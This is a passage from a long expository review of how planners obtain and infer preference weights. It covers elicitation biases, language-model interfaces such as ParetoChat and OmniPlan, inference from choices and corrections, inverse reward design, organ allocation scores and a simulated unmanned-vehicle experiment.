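An analyst can easily correct the error if they know how far the operator moves from equal weights towards the true ones. If the operator stops halfway, the true weight is twice the stated weight minus the equal share, which for each kind of boat is 2 × 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.15. However, the strength of the pull towards equal weights is hard to estimate and may vary from person to person. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) instead tested whether instruction and training could reduce the bias, working with 30 students, local citizens, experts and summer residents on the regulation of a lake and river system,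 according to the table in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*.

### Starting points and disagreement between methods

Equal weights are only one possible starting point. In swing weighting, operators give the most important goal 100 points and work downwards. In SMART, an older rating method, they usually give the least important goal 10 points and work upwards. If people adjust too little from the number they start with, swing weighting will give the less important goals too much weight and SMART will give the important ones too little. The best-worst method starts from both the most and the least important goals, which may partly cancel the error. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) cites studies of anchoring in all three methods, as well as in trade-off questions, so we can't assume that a method with numerical anchors is neutral.

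Methods can also produce different weights for reasons other than rounding or ranks. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weighting or direct ratings did. A planner may therefore prioritise that attribute more strongly if its operator answers trade-off questions than if the operator hands out points, even if the answers are honest in both cases.

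In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, a larger study, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 students weight attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site. The students used ratios, swings, trade-offs and "pricing out", in which people say how much money a change is worth. The researchers checked whether each method was internally consistent, whether the methods agreed with one another, and whether the weights matched an external standard. Agreement between methods is only a limited test, because methods can share an error. The students in Aachen overweighted the detailed objectives with several techniques, and those techniques could have agreed with one another despite the error.

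People may not have fixed weights for a method to find. Ceyhan cites a 1997 paper by Korhonen and Wallenius, who watched people using decision software go back to options they had rejected, make mistakes, and develop preferences they hadn't had at the start. Their final choice could depend on where they began. If an operator works out what they want while answering the questions, the analyst may learn more from a second round of questions than from a better formula.

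A practical response is to keep the uncertainty in the weights and check whether it affects the decision. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) does this for groups. Each member gives swing weights relative to the same 100-point goal, and the highest and lowest answers for each goal set a range. The group can then concentrate on the disagreements that affect the decision. If coverage and tracking are the only goals, two commanders who set the coverage weight at 0.6 and 0.9 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the planner returns plan A for both. If they chose 0.4 and 0.6, they would need to discuss it, because the planner would return different plans.

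### Asking for a plan in ordinary language

Careful questioning takes time. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), Bergup, Finke and colleagues held structured interviews with eleven stakeholders about the future energy supply of a German university campus. They generated 691 possible systems from the stakeholders' goals and ranked them by the stakeholders' stated preferences. That effort is reasonable for an energy system that will last decades, but a dispatcher with a queue of orders needs a quicker method.

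Ceyhan's system, ParetoChat, lets people describe what they want without setting numeric weights. In one conversation about a delivery problem, a user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time. ParetoChat weighted the two goals equally and returned a plan that cost 9,000 euros and took 36 minutes per order. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got 34 minutes for 25,000 euros. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between and got 35 minutes for 14,000 euros. The user only had to judge whether saving a minute was worth thousands of euros, not how important cost was in general. This avoids part of the range problem, because the user reacts to actual amounts.

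But the translation can go wrong. In a session on historical data from one city, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, a user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8 and returned a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked it to reduce the delay further and say what the minimum was, ParetoChat used the same weights and returned the same plan. At the third request it raised the weight to 0.9, which cut the delay to 285 minutes but added 35 minutes of travel to pick up the orders.

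Somebody who asks for the minimum delay wants delay ranked strictly ahead of every other goal. ParetoChat switched to strict ranking only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name. The new plan had the same 285 minutes of delay as the previous one and was worse on another goal. The user had therefore lost little by the mistranslation, but couldn't have known that without the technical term. Ceyhan's safeguard is to show users the weights behind each plan so that they can correct them, but the system was supposed to spare users from working with those numbers.

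### Tests with simulated users

In Ceyhan's main experiment, a language model played the decision maker instead of a person. After it saw each plan, it received the plan's value, which was set by a hidden formula. The table shows results averaged over 30 runs on a problem with three goals, where the hidden formula was a weighted sum. The value gap is how far the chosen plan fell short of the best one, as a share of the distance between the best and worst Pareto-optimal plans. NIMBUS and the reference-point method are established interactive methods in which users classify the goals or set target levels.

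| Method | Plans reviewed | Runs that found the best plan | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 0.016 |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 0.042 |
| ParetoChat, told to try at least 15 times | 10.9 | 9 | 0.017 |

ParetoChat showed the simulated user about a third as many plans before finding reasonable ones. With more attempts, it did about as well as the reference-point method. But when the hidden formula wasn't a weighted sum, it had the largest value gap of the three methods on all four kinds of problem.

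Unlike people, the simulated user could look up exactly how much it liked each plan. It also ran on the same model as ParetoChat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have made its requests easier for ParetoChat to interpret. The experiment therefore tests how well an interface serves someone who already has stable preferences, but it can't show whether people have them.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models supply the preferences. Three copies of a small model played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights.

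The first ratings looked sensible. When the researchers lengthened the waiting time in the clinic's description by 25 to 40 minutes, the agents raised their rating for waiting by an average of 0.6 points. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, agents also gave more weight to their own role's concern than agents in the other two roles did.

Then the agents discussed their ratings for three rounds. After they exchanged scores, only three of the 12 role differences clearly remained, and six had clearly reversed. When they exchanged arguments as well, one remained and three reversed. Discussion didn't reliably improve agreement, and in the high-overtime condition the agents' weights ended up about twice as far apart as before. Averaging the scores instead would have kept all 12 differences, because averaging moves everyone closer together without changing their order.

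With the average weights from discussions about a clinic with high overtime, the scheduling program produced schedules with 27 more minutes of patient waiting, 10 fewer minutes of idle time and 10 fewer minutes of overtime than with the weights from discussions about long waits. Boresta and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules also depend on how they scaled the goals, since they divided total waiting time by 120 minutes and idle time and overtime by 60. The weights were ratings of importance, the kind that people in Fischer's experiments gave without regard to range.

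The agents did no better when they had to choose between pairs of emergency-department plans, because their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Boresta and colleagues don't claim that any of these weights match those of real patients or staff, and a clinic that used them would be guessing that they do.

### What "and" means

A request in ordinary language often doesn't contain enough information to determine the weights. *OmniPlan* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides where to run computing tasks in a network. GPT-4o extracts what the user said about each of seven goals, a second program scores each phrase on a scale from "no demand" to "the greatest demand", and the system scales the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a request joins two goals with "and", such as maximising bandwidth and minimising latency (delay), the language model often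 gives them identical scores, so they start with equal weights.

A user whose weights are equal may have wanted them that way or may just not have stated a preference. Zhu and colleagues' tuning program can't separate equal weights, so they add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each. The program then adjusts the weights according to how the plans perform. Which goal ends up with more weight may therefore depend partly on chance, although asking the user one question could have settled it.

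In another test, the user gave bandwidth "the highest priority", followed by latency and memory use. Bandwidth started with a weight of 0.65 and the other two with 0.18 each. After tuning, bandwidth and latency both had a weight of about 0.39, with latency very slightly ahead. The tuned plan carried 9 gigabits per second instead of 3, and latency fell from 691 milliseconds to 258. The solver doesn't put its measures on a common scale, so the weights don't show how important each measure is. A user who read them that way would wrongly conclude that the system hadn't followed the request.

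OmniPlan translated 82 percent of 50 test requests correctly, compared with 72 percent for simple keyword rules. The requests were synthetic, so no user could say whether the weights matched what they had meant. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, three graduate researchers each tried up to ten sets of weights for three requests, and even their best result was worse than OmniPlan's on latency, throughput and memory. This suggests that turning a written request into solver weights by hand is hard, although the researchers were interpreting someone else's wishes rather than their own.

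### Who gets a lung

Public bodies sometimes have to combine the weights of experts and lay people. In an early attempt in 1990, Keeney and colleagues tested whether analysts could elicit lay values and compare them with expert ones by asking nine engineers and 14 social science teachers to assess long-term energy policies. Such weights affect who lives when donor lungs are allocated in the United States.

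The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, introduced the lung allocation score in 2005. For each patient, the score used estimates of W, the days they would live over the next year without a transplant, and P, the days they would live in the first year after one.

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1095

The 730 and 1,095 only put the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The important number is the 2, which makes a day on the waiting list count twice as much as a day after the transplant. A patient with 100 days to live without a transplant and 300 with one scores 76, while a patient with 300 and 350 scores 44.

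In March 2023 the OPTN replaced this with a composite allocation score, which adds up points for more goals:

| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 |
| Access for children (20) and past living donors (5) | 25 |
| Difficulty of finding a match: blood type, height and immune sensitivity (5 each) | 15 |
| Efficiency of transporting and placing the organ | 10 |

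Urgency and survival after the transplant now have equal weight, and the new score uses survival over five years instead of one. While drafting the rules, the OPTN invited patients, relatives, transplant professionals and other members of the public to compare the goals in pairs, using the AHP. Its lung committee chose the weights after considering the answers alongside simulations of how different weights would affect transplants and deaths.

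The simulations probably corrected for some of the AHP's weaknesses. People who compare "medical urgency" with "access for children" in the abstract are rating importance, and they may have different ranges in mind. A committee that sees the likely number of deaths under each set of weights can react to consequences, much as ParetoChat's user reacted to euros and minutes.

The points scale matters as well as the weight. In the new score, blood type could count for at most 5 points in 100, and the scale set how many of those points each blood type earned. Patients with type O blood, who can only receive lungs from type O donors, were getting fewer transplants under this score than the OPTN had intended. Later in 2023, the OPTN changed the number of points each blood type earns and left the maximum at 5.

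Early monitoring found that transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, while donor lungs travelled further. Comparing outcomes before and after the change can't isolate the effect of the weights, because the new system also removed fixed geographic boundaries and changed how it estimated survival. Five-year survival after transplant, one of the two most heavily weighted goals, can't be assessed until March 2028, when the first patients to receive lungs under the new score reach the five-year mark.

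## Inferring weights from choices, corrections and demonstrations

An operator who can't say how much tracking matters may still know at once which of two surveillance plans looks better. Inference methods rely on that ability. A program records what people choose, correct or do, then searches for weights that would explain it. Nobody has to state a weight, so the biases that distort stated weights have less effect. But the program needs a model of how people choose, including how often they pick something they don't want.

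### Weights from pairwise choices

The usual model is logistic. If f(a) lists plan a's scores on each goal and w lists a person's weights, the chance that the person picks a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (f(a) − f(b))))

The dot means multiplying each goal's difference by its weight and adding the results. For example, an operator with weights of 2 on coverage and 1 on tracking might choose between surveillance plan A, which scores 0.9 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking, and plan B, which scores 0.5 on both. A is 0.4 better on coverage and 0.3 worse on tracking, so the weighted difference is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. The operator picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

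The weights don't have to add up to 1 here, because their size also matters. Weights of 20 and 10 express the same trade-off as 2 and 1, but an operator with the larger weights would pick A 99 percent of the time. The model allows for mistakes, which it assumes are random and happen mostly when two plans are almost equally good.

A program usually estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose an operator picks A over plan C (0.2 on coverage, 0.9 on tracking) seven times in ten. The best fit has a coverage weight 1.21 higher than the tracking weight. Weights of 2.21 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do 5.21 and 4, which describe someone who cares almost equally about both goals. The program needs the operator's choices between other pairs of plans to distinguish between these two sets of weights.

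More answers don't help if the formula can't represent the person's preferences. Suppose an operator always prefers B to both A and C. No weighted sum ranks B first, so the best-fitting non-negative weights are zero on both goals, which would describe someone who chooses at random. The operator was consistent, but preferences that the formula can't express count as error in this model.

### Choosing the next question

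Comparisons take people's time, so many programs try to ask only useful questions. If an operator never makes mistakes and picks A over C, coverage must have more than half the total weight. Asking about A and B next would be pointless, because anyone with such weights prefers A. A better question compares A with a new plan, D, that scores 0.8 on coverage and 0.5 on tracking. People prefer A if coverage has more than 75 percent of the weight and D if it has less, so the answer halves the remaining range. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the coverage weight to a range of about 0.001.

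A single wrong answer would ruin this procedure, because the program would discard the half containing the true weight. Probabilistic methods avoid this by treating weights that conflict with an answer as less likely instead of ruling them out. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) estimate weights from the logistic model. To pick the next pair of solutions, they use an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreements show where the answers so far leave doubt. On a computer-configuration task and a routing problem, their method needed fewer questions than earlier ones and found better solutions.

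Few older systems choose questions this carefully. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 21 interactive algorithms. Eight pick questions at random, and three use active learning, which looks for the most informative question. The paper's own method uses active learning but no weights. It builds a decision tree from thresholds that separate the preferred plans from the rejected ones. For the operator who prefers B, the tree could test whether coverage is at least 0.4 and then whether tracking is at least 0.4, which puts B first. On synthetic benchmarks, the method was better than two rivals at finding the most preferred solution, though its final set of solutions was slightly worse on average.

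Experts sometimes find it easier to state a number than to answer more questions. In *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues studied a planner for air cargo missions. Their program learned a strict ranking of lateness, crew type, rest stops and flying time from experts' choices between plans. It started with all four ranked equally and demoted any that predicted the wrong choice. The method is guaranteed to work only if the choices contain no errors or ties, which the team assumed.

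The experts found a strict ranking too rigid. Someone might put flying time ahead of punctuality, but not if saving half an hour in the air would delay the cargo by more than a day. Yaman and colleagues added a decision tree for such exceptions and let the experts set its thresholds directly. The researchers judged that an expert would already have a number in mind and that repeated comparisons to find it would only be frustrating. Their published results come from automated experiments that compared plans using preferences the researchers had specified. The adjusted planner produced the top-ranked plan for three of five missions. The other two left so little choice that it usually returned the same plans as before.

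### Weights and targets from a ranking

Ordinal regression also starts from statements such as "B is at least as good as A", but it has no probabilities. It looks for settings of the formula that reproduce the statements with as little correction as possible. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, use it to infer both weights and target levels. Their formula is a variant of the Chebyshev form:

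U(a) = (1 − ρ) × minⱼ wⱼ(gⱼ(a) − rⱼ) + ρ × Σ wⱼ(gⱼ(a) − rⱼ)

Here gⱼ(a) is the plan's score on goal j, rⱼ is the target, and ρ is a number close to zero. A plan's value depends mainly on the goal where it does worst against its target. Because people may contradict themselves, the program can raise or lower any plan's value by a correction. It finds the weights and targets that keep the total correction smallest, and so explains people's choices with as little contradiction as possible.

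This formula can describe the operator who prefers B. With weights of 0.5 and targets of 0.9 on both goals, and ignoring the small ρ terms, B has a value of −0.2, while A and C each have −0.35. The formula therefore fits the two statements without any correction, whereas a weighted sum would need a correction of at least 0.05.

But targets of 0.6 also work, giving B −0.05 and the others −0.2. A program that displayed "your target is 90 percent" would therefore be showing the operator a figure that their choices can't reveal. Barbati and Greco warn that other sets of targets can give the same ranking as the inferred one. If a goal gets a weight of zero, its target could be anything. They suggest moving the targets close to the best achievable scores so that people can interpret them, and choosing the most balanced weights among those that fit equally well. These conventions are sensible but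 add no evidence about what the person wants. Barbati and Greco illustrate the method with a teaching example and do not test it on real decision makers.

### Corrections to a plan

A person looking at a robot's planned route may know only that the robot should go faster or keep further left. Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, turn such remarks into weights. Their robots minimise a weighted sum of costs, such as straying from the path or coming near an obstacle. For each cost, they calculate a consistency score:

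score of cost r = a · (−wᵣ F∇ℓᵣ)

The correction a gives the direction the person wants the plan to move. The term ∇ℓᵣ shows how the cost responds to the robot's controls, and F translates small changes in the controls into changes in the whole plan. The score is positive if the cost pushes the plan in the requested direction and negative if it pushes the other way. When no constraints apply, the pushes cancel out at an optimal plan, so if some costs support the correction, others must oppose it.

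In one simulation, a robot slowed down because its sensors had wrongly reported an obstacle. When Barron and Zhang entered a correction asking for more speed, the obstacle cost had the most negative score, and the robot sped up when they removed that cost. Someone checking which costs were largest one second into the plan would instead have blamed the costs for being off the path and below the desired speed. The obstacle cost was zero then, because the robot was still about four seconds away from the supposed obstacle.

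The program fits weights by penalising costs that oppose the corrections. It doesn't require the plan to satisfy every correction, since the robot's physics may make some impossible. It assumes that each correction points in the right direction, although a person might misjudge which change would help. The tests didn't examine such errors because a computer generated the corrections. It did so whenever the robot was more than 0.25 metres from its path or 0.25 metres per second from its desired speed. After 22 rounds, no corrections remained.

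### Finished plans as evidence

Inverse optimisation takes a plan that somebody made and looks for the weights under which that plan would be the best one available, so nobody has to answer questions. A hospital could apply it to its approved radiotherapy plans, for example. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same with demonstrations, such as a recording of a person driving.

In its strictest form, inverse optimisation assumes that people make no mistakes. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that better plans are more likely:

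P(plan) ∝ exp(w · f(plan))

An operator with weights of 2 and 1 would choose A with probability 0.48, B with 0.29 and C with 0.24. With only two plans, this becomes the logistic model.

Barron and Zhang point out that good demonstrations are expensive for autonomous vehicles and unnatural for robots with many joints. Comparisons are also hard to collect for driving, because nobody can replay real traffic from the same starting point to get a second version.

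Even perfect demonstrations leave the weights uncertain. An operator who picks A from the three surveillance plans could have any coverage weight from 0.5 to 1 (if the two weights add up to 1). Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't separate them. The ambiguity does no harm while A, B and C are the only options. When plan D becomes available, the planner should return A if the coverage weight is 0.9 and D if it is 0.6, and we can't tell from the operator's past choices which weight is right.

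### Coded weights as evidence

The same ambiguity affects weights that designers write themselves. If they code a coverage weight of 0.8 and approve the planner after testing it on A, B and C, the test gives them no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.6, which would have produced the same behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the coded weights as evidence about what the designers want and interprets them in light of the situations the designers had in mind.

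The method assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well where they test them:

P(coded weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test setting)

The number β measures how good the designers are at choosing weights. If β is zero, the coded weights carry no information about the true weights. If it is large, the designers almost always find weights that do well in testing. The program then infers a range of plausible true weights from the coded ones.

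A planner can use that range to be cautious. With the coded weight of 0.8, A scores 0.76 and D scores 0.74, so an ordinary planner would choose A. But if any coverage weight from 0.5 to 1 is plausible, A could score as low as 0.55, while D scores at least 0.65. A planner that guards against the worst case would choose D. It could also query the designers, an approach that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be important in future work.

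Inverse reward design falls between hand-coding weights and learning them. Designers still write the weights and choose the tests, but the program does not treat the weights as correct in every situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the imaginary designer had forgotten. The robot entered lava less often when it used their method than when it followed the coded weights literally. The method also helped when the robot could not recognise lava and had only raw measurements of each square. It did less well when the designer's weights applied to terrain labels from a classifier, because the program then had to infer weights on the raw measurements from behaviour planned using those labels.

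Caution has a drawback, because the robot would also avoid a pot of gold if the designer hadn't mentioned one. The method assumes that designers' errors are independent, but Booth's participants often shared the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors may be systematic. Their experiments involved no human designers, and they left such studies to later work.

### Kidneys and 8,092 choices

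In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the swaps, and committees often set the weights that give some patients priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) estimated such weights from the choices of lay people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

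First, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes of patients an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Participants named age as acceptable 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The researchers kept the first three. Their instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

Another 289 people then imagined that they had one kidney to give to one of two patients. Each attribute had two levels, making eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. To estimate a score p for each kind of patient, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is

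P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logistic model again, with p = exp(w · f). The table shows the scores, along with the evenly spaced weights that Freedman and colleagues used in a later test.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Estimated score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
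| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Taking logarithms gives approximate weights for the attributes. Compared with the top patient, being 70 instead of 30 subtracts 2.7 points, heavy drinking subtracts 2.3, and skin cancer in remission subtracts 1.4. These weights apply only to the levels in the survey, so the deduction for age would presumably have been smaller if the older patients had been 50.

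The algorithm used the scores only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the highest-scoring set of patients among the solutions of that size. Freedman and colleagues didn't let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody in the survey had compared saving two patients of one kind with saving three of another.

In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but with them the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB, or both.

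The matches barely changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the estimated scores with the evenly spaced weights, which keep the same order. The two sets of weights can still disagree. If the choice were between saving the first and last patients in the table and saving the second and third, the estimated scores would favour the first and last, by 1.003 to 0.339, while the evenly spaced weights would favour the second and third, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases seem to have had little effect in the simulations. The result is reassuring for anyone worried about setting weights precisely, but it applies to weights that only break ties.

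Freedman and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as moral importance. The gap between 1.000 and 0.236 means that about four in five people would choose the first patient over the second, but those people might think the difference is small. The researchers did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they said should involve doctors, patients and other stakeholders.

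### The same question on different days

One set of scores for 289 people also does not show whether their choices differ because of disagreement or error. If 63 percent of choices favour one patient, the Bradley-Terry model gives the same scores whether each person chooses that patient 63 percent of the time or 63 percent of people always choose that patient.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected the data needed to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. They put the same choices about who should receive a kidney to 30 people in one study and 82 in another, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one controversial case from the second study, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Overall, 63 percent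 of answers favoured the first patient, but individuals gave their own more frequent answer 86 percent of the time. That figure would have been about 65 percent if everyone had shared the same weights and differed only by chance, so most of the disagreement was between people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses such differences, using data on human participants from the same Duke University group.

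Individuals changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time. They rarely did so in easy cases, where they gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time in the second study. This partly supports the logistic model, which predicts more errors when the options are close. But Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions. People may have weighed the attributes differently from one day to the next, whereas the logistic model assumes fixed weights.

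Active questioning could make this worse. As a program's estimate improves, the most informative comparisons tend to be between plans the person finds almost equally good, and people answer those least reliably.

### Missing goals and old habits

A goal missing from the model can distort the estimated weights on the others. Suppose an operator's true weights are 2 on coverage, 1 on tracking and −1 on fuel use, but the program models only coverage and tracking. If fuel use rises by one unit for each unit of coverage in all the plans the operator sees, the added fuel use cancels half the value of the added coverage, and the program will estimate a coverage weight of 1 instead of 2. It will predict the operator's choices well until the fleet gets boats whose fuel use doesn't depend on the area they search. It will then give coverage half the weight it should.

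The kidney study may have this kind of distortion. The descriptions gave patients' ages but not how many years of life a transplant would add. Participants who favoured the younger patient may have cared about the extra years rather than age itself.

Faulty information can distort weights too. In another of Barron and Zhang's simulations, a robot followed a vehicle moving at a steady speed, but the robot's predictions wrongly showed the vehicle braking after the first second. The program fitted weights that gave following distance and relative speed almost no influence from that point on. The robot then kept its distance to within 0.15 metres, as the researchers wanted. But those weights compensate for a bad prediction and don't measure how much anyone cares about following distance. Engineers who fixed the predictions would need to fit the weights again.

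Choices may also reflect habit. If dispatchers always refuel at one airfield because an old form listed it first, they will appear from their past plans to value that airfield highly. More data won't correct this, because habits don't average out as random mistakes do. Dawes's formulas outperformed the judges they imitated by being more consistent, but a formula fitted to someone with a bad habit will apply the habit consistently too. Unlike records of past work, surveys can control for some habits. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the patients for half of their participants, and Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order between sessions.

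### Comparisons against adjustable limits

Few studies have asked people to use several of these methods and compared the results. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) did so with 21 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers chose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour to suit a brief. They used pairwise comparisons, full rankings, partial rankings and a new system that let them set a desired level and a strict limit for each goal, then adjust both after seeing some options.

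The new system infers weights from the adjustments. It treats the options closest to a user's new limit as the ones that interest that user most, and it allows for random errors in the levels people state. By the second round, it had found better options than pairwise comparisons or full rankings did, although both differences were only just significant (p = 0.05). Its advantage over partial rankings was not significant (p = 0.07). The workers also rated each method from 1 to 5.

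| Method | Mental effort | Ability to express preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable limits | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Comparing options took less effort than setting limits, as supporters of inference would expect, but the workers felt it let them express less of what they wanted. However, the new system differed in more than the type of feedback, because it also chose its options differently and looked for good alternatives that the user might have missed.

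Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations with artificial users that followed fixed rules, and when one expert used the methods on three past radiotherapy cases. But the workers had a brief describing what to look for, so their results show how well each method conveys a given goal, not whether the inferred weights would match people's own goals.

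## Experiments in which operators changed a planner's weights

Weights can match what an operator wants and still produce a bad mission, for instance if the operator sets them too late. One way to find out how much this matters is to compare missions run by people who can change a planner's weights with missions run by people given a planner they can't change, as Clare and colleagues did with a simulated fleet. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) gives a fuller account of the experiment, including average scores and a software fault.

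Complaints from an earlier study with the same simulator prompted the experiment. Everyone in that study used a planner with a fixed objective function, and about 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating. One wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". However, the operators who cooperated best with the planner also performed better and were less busy. Clare predicted that operators who could change the weights would perform better overall, have a lower mental workload and spend less time replanning.

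### Three groups, four vehicles

Each operator supervised an aeroplane, a helicopter, a boat and an armed aircraft. Ten targets moved around a map of land and water, and operators saw a target only once a vehicle had detected it. Three targets were hostile, three were friendly and four were unknown. Messages during the mission revealed that two of the unknown targets were also hostile.

Operators identified the targets, approved every missile launch and could ask for a search of a particular area. When the planner found a schedule that scored at least 5 percent better than the current one, a button flashed, and the operator could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to add tasks to it.

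The 30 participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. They formed three groups of ten. The fixed group could not change the objective function. The single-goal group could give high priority to one of five goals at a time, and the multiple-goal group could give it to any combination of them. High priority meant a weight of 1, and low priority meant a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, where it meant 0.

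The researchers offered only these two levels to keep operators from anchoring on a starting value. They chose the values after pilot tests, aiming for vehicle behaviour that operators would find intuitive. Operators therefore chose from preset settings, five in the single-goal group and 32 in the multiple-goal group.

Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, in varying order. In the standard mission, participants were ordered to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the changing mission, new orders arrived every five minutes. The last two columns of the table give the closest match that each group's controls allowed.

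| Minutes | Orders | Single-goal group | Multiple-goal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is low priority. Destroy nothing. | Coverage | Coverage |
| 5–10 | Search the two southern quadrants, then track known targets. Destroy nothing. | Search tasks | Search tasks and tracking |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. | Tracking | Tracking, fuel and destruction |
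| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. | Destruction | Destruction |

Neither group could make a goal the second priority. Operators in the multiple-goal group could only make saving fuel as important as tracking or one-twentieth as important. The single-goal group had a worse problem, because choosing any goal other than destruction set the weight on destruction to zero. The standard mission called for both tracking and destruction, so these operators had to keep switching between the two.

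### Similar scores at the end

Clare and colleagues measured overall performance in four ways and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. The table shows the averages from Clare's thesis.

| Measure | Mission | Fixed | Single-goal | Multiple-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Standard | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| | Changing | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found | Standard | 72% | 87% | 84% |
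| | Changing | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time that vehicles tracked targets | Standard | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| | Changing | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Hostile targets destroyed, out of 5 | Standard | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| | Changing | excluded | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The experiment was too small to show that the groups performed equally well. In the standard mission, the multiple-goal group covered 3.7 percentage points more of the map than the fixed group. With ten people in each group and the spread that Clare reports, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 13.5 points better, so control over the weights could have made a large difference that went undetected. In the changing mission, all three groups found about nine in ten targets, which left little room for any group to do much better than the others on that measure.

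The "excluded" entry is due to the software fault. During the first ten minutes of the changing mission, the fixed group's planner kept proposing attacks that the orders prohibited. Operators had to refuse by pressing a button that also relabelled the target as unknown. All ten operators pressed it at least once, and many never changed the label back once the orders allowed attacks. Clare therefore left out the fixed group's count for that mission. The journal article reports no difference in targets destroyed but doesn't mention the exclusion.

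The fault counts partly against the fixed objective function, because the other two groups could stop the proposals by giving destruction a weight of zero. But a designer could also have fixed it with a rule that blocks attacks until the orders permit them.

Clare's analysis may have missed a real difference in targets found in the standard mission, where the fixed group found 72 percent and the single-goal group 87 percent. The test combined both missions, and the near-identical scores in the changing mission diluted the gap. A simple t-test on the standard mission alone gives a p-value of about 0.005. This is only a hint, because picking the largest gap in a table after seeing the results tends to produce a small p-value.

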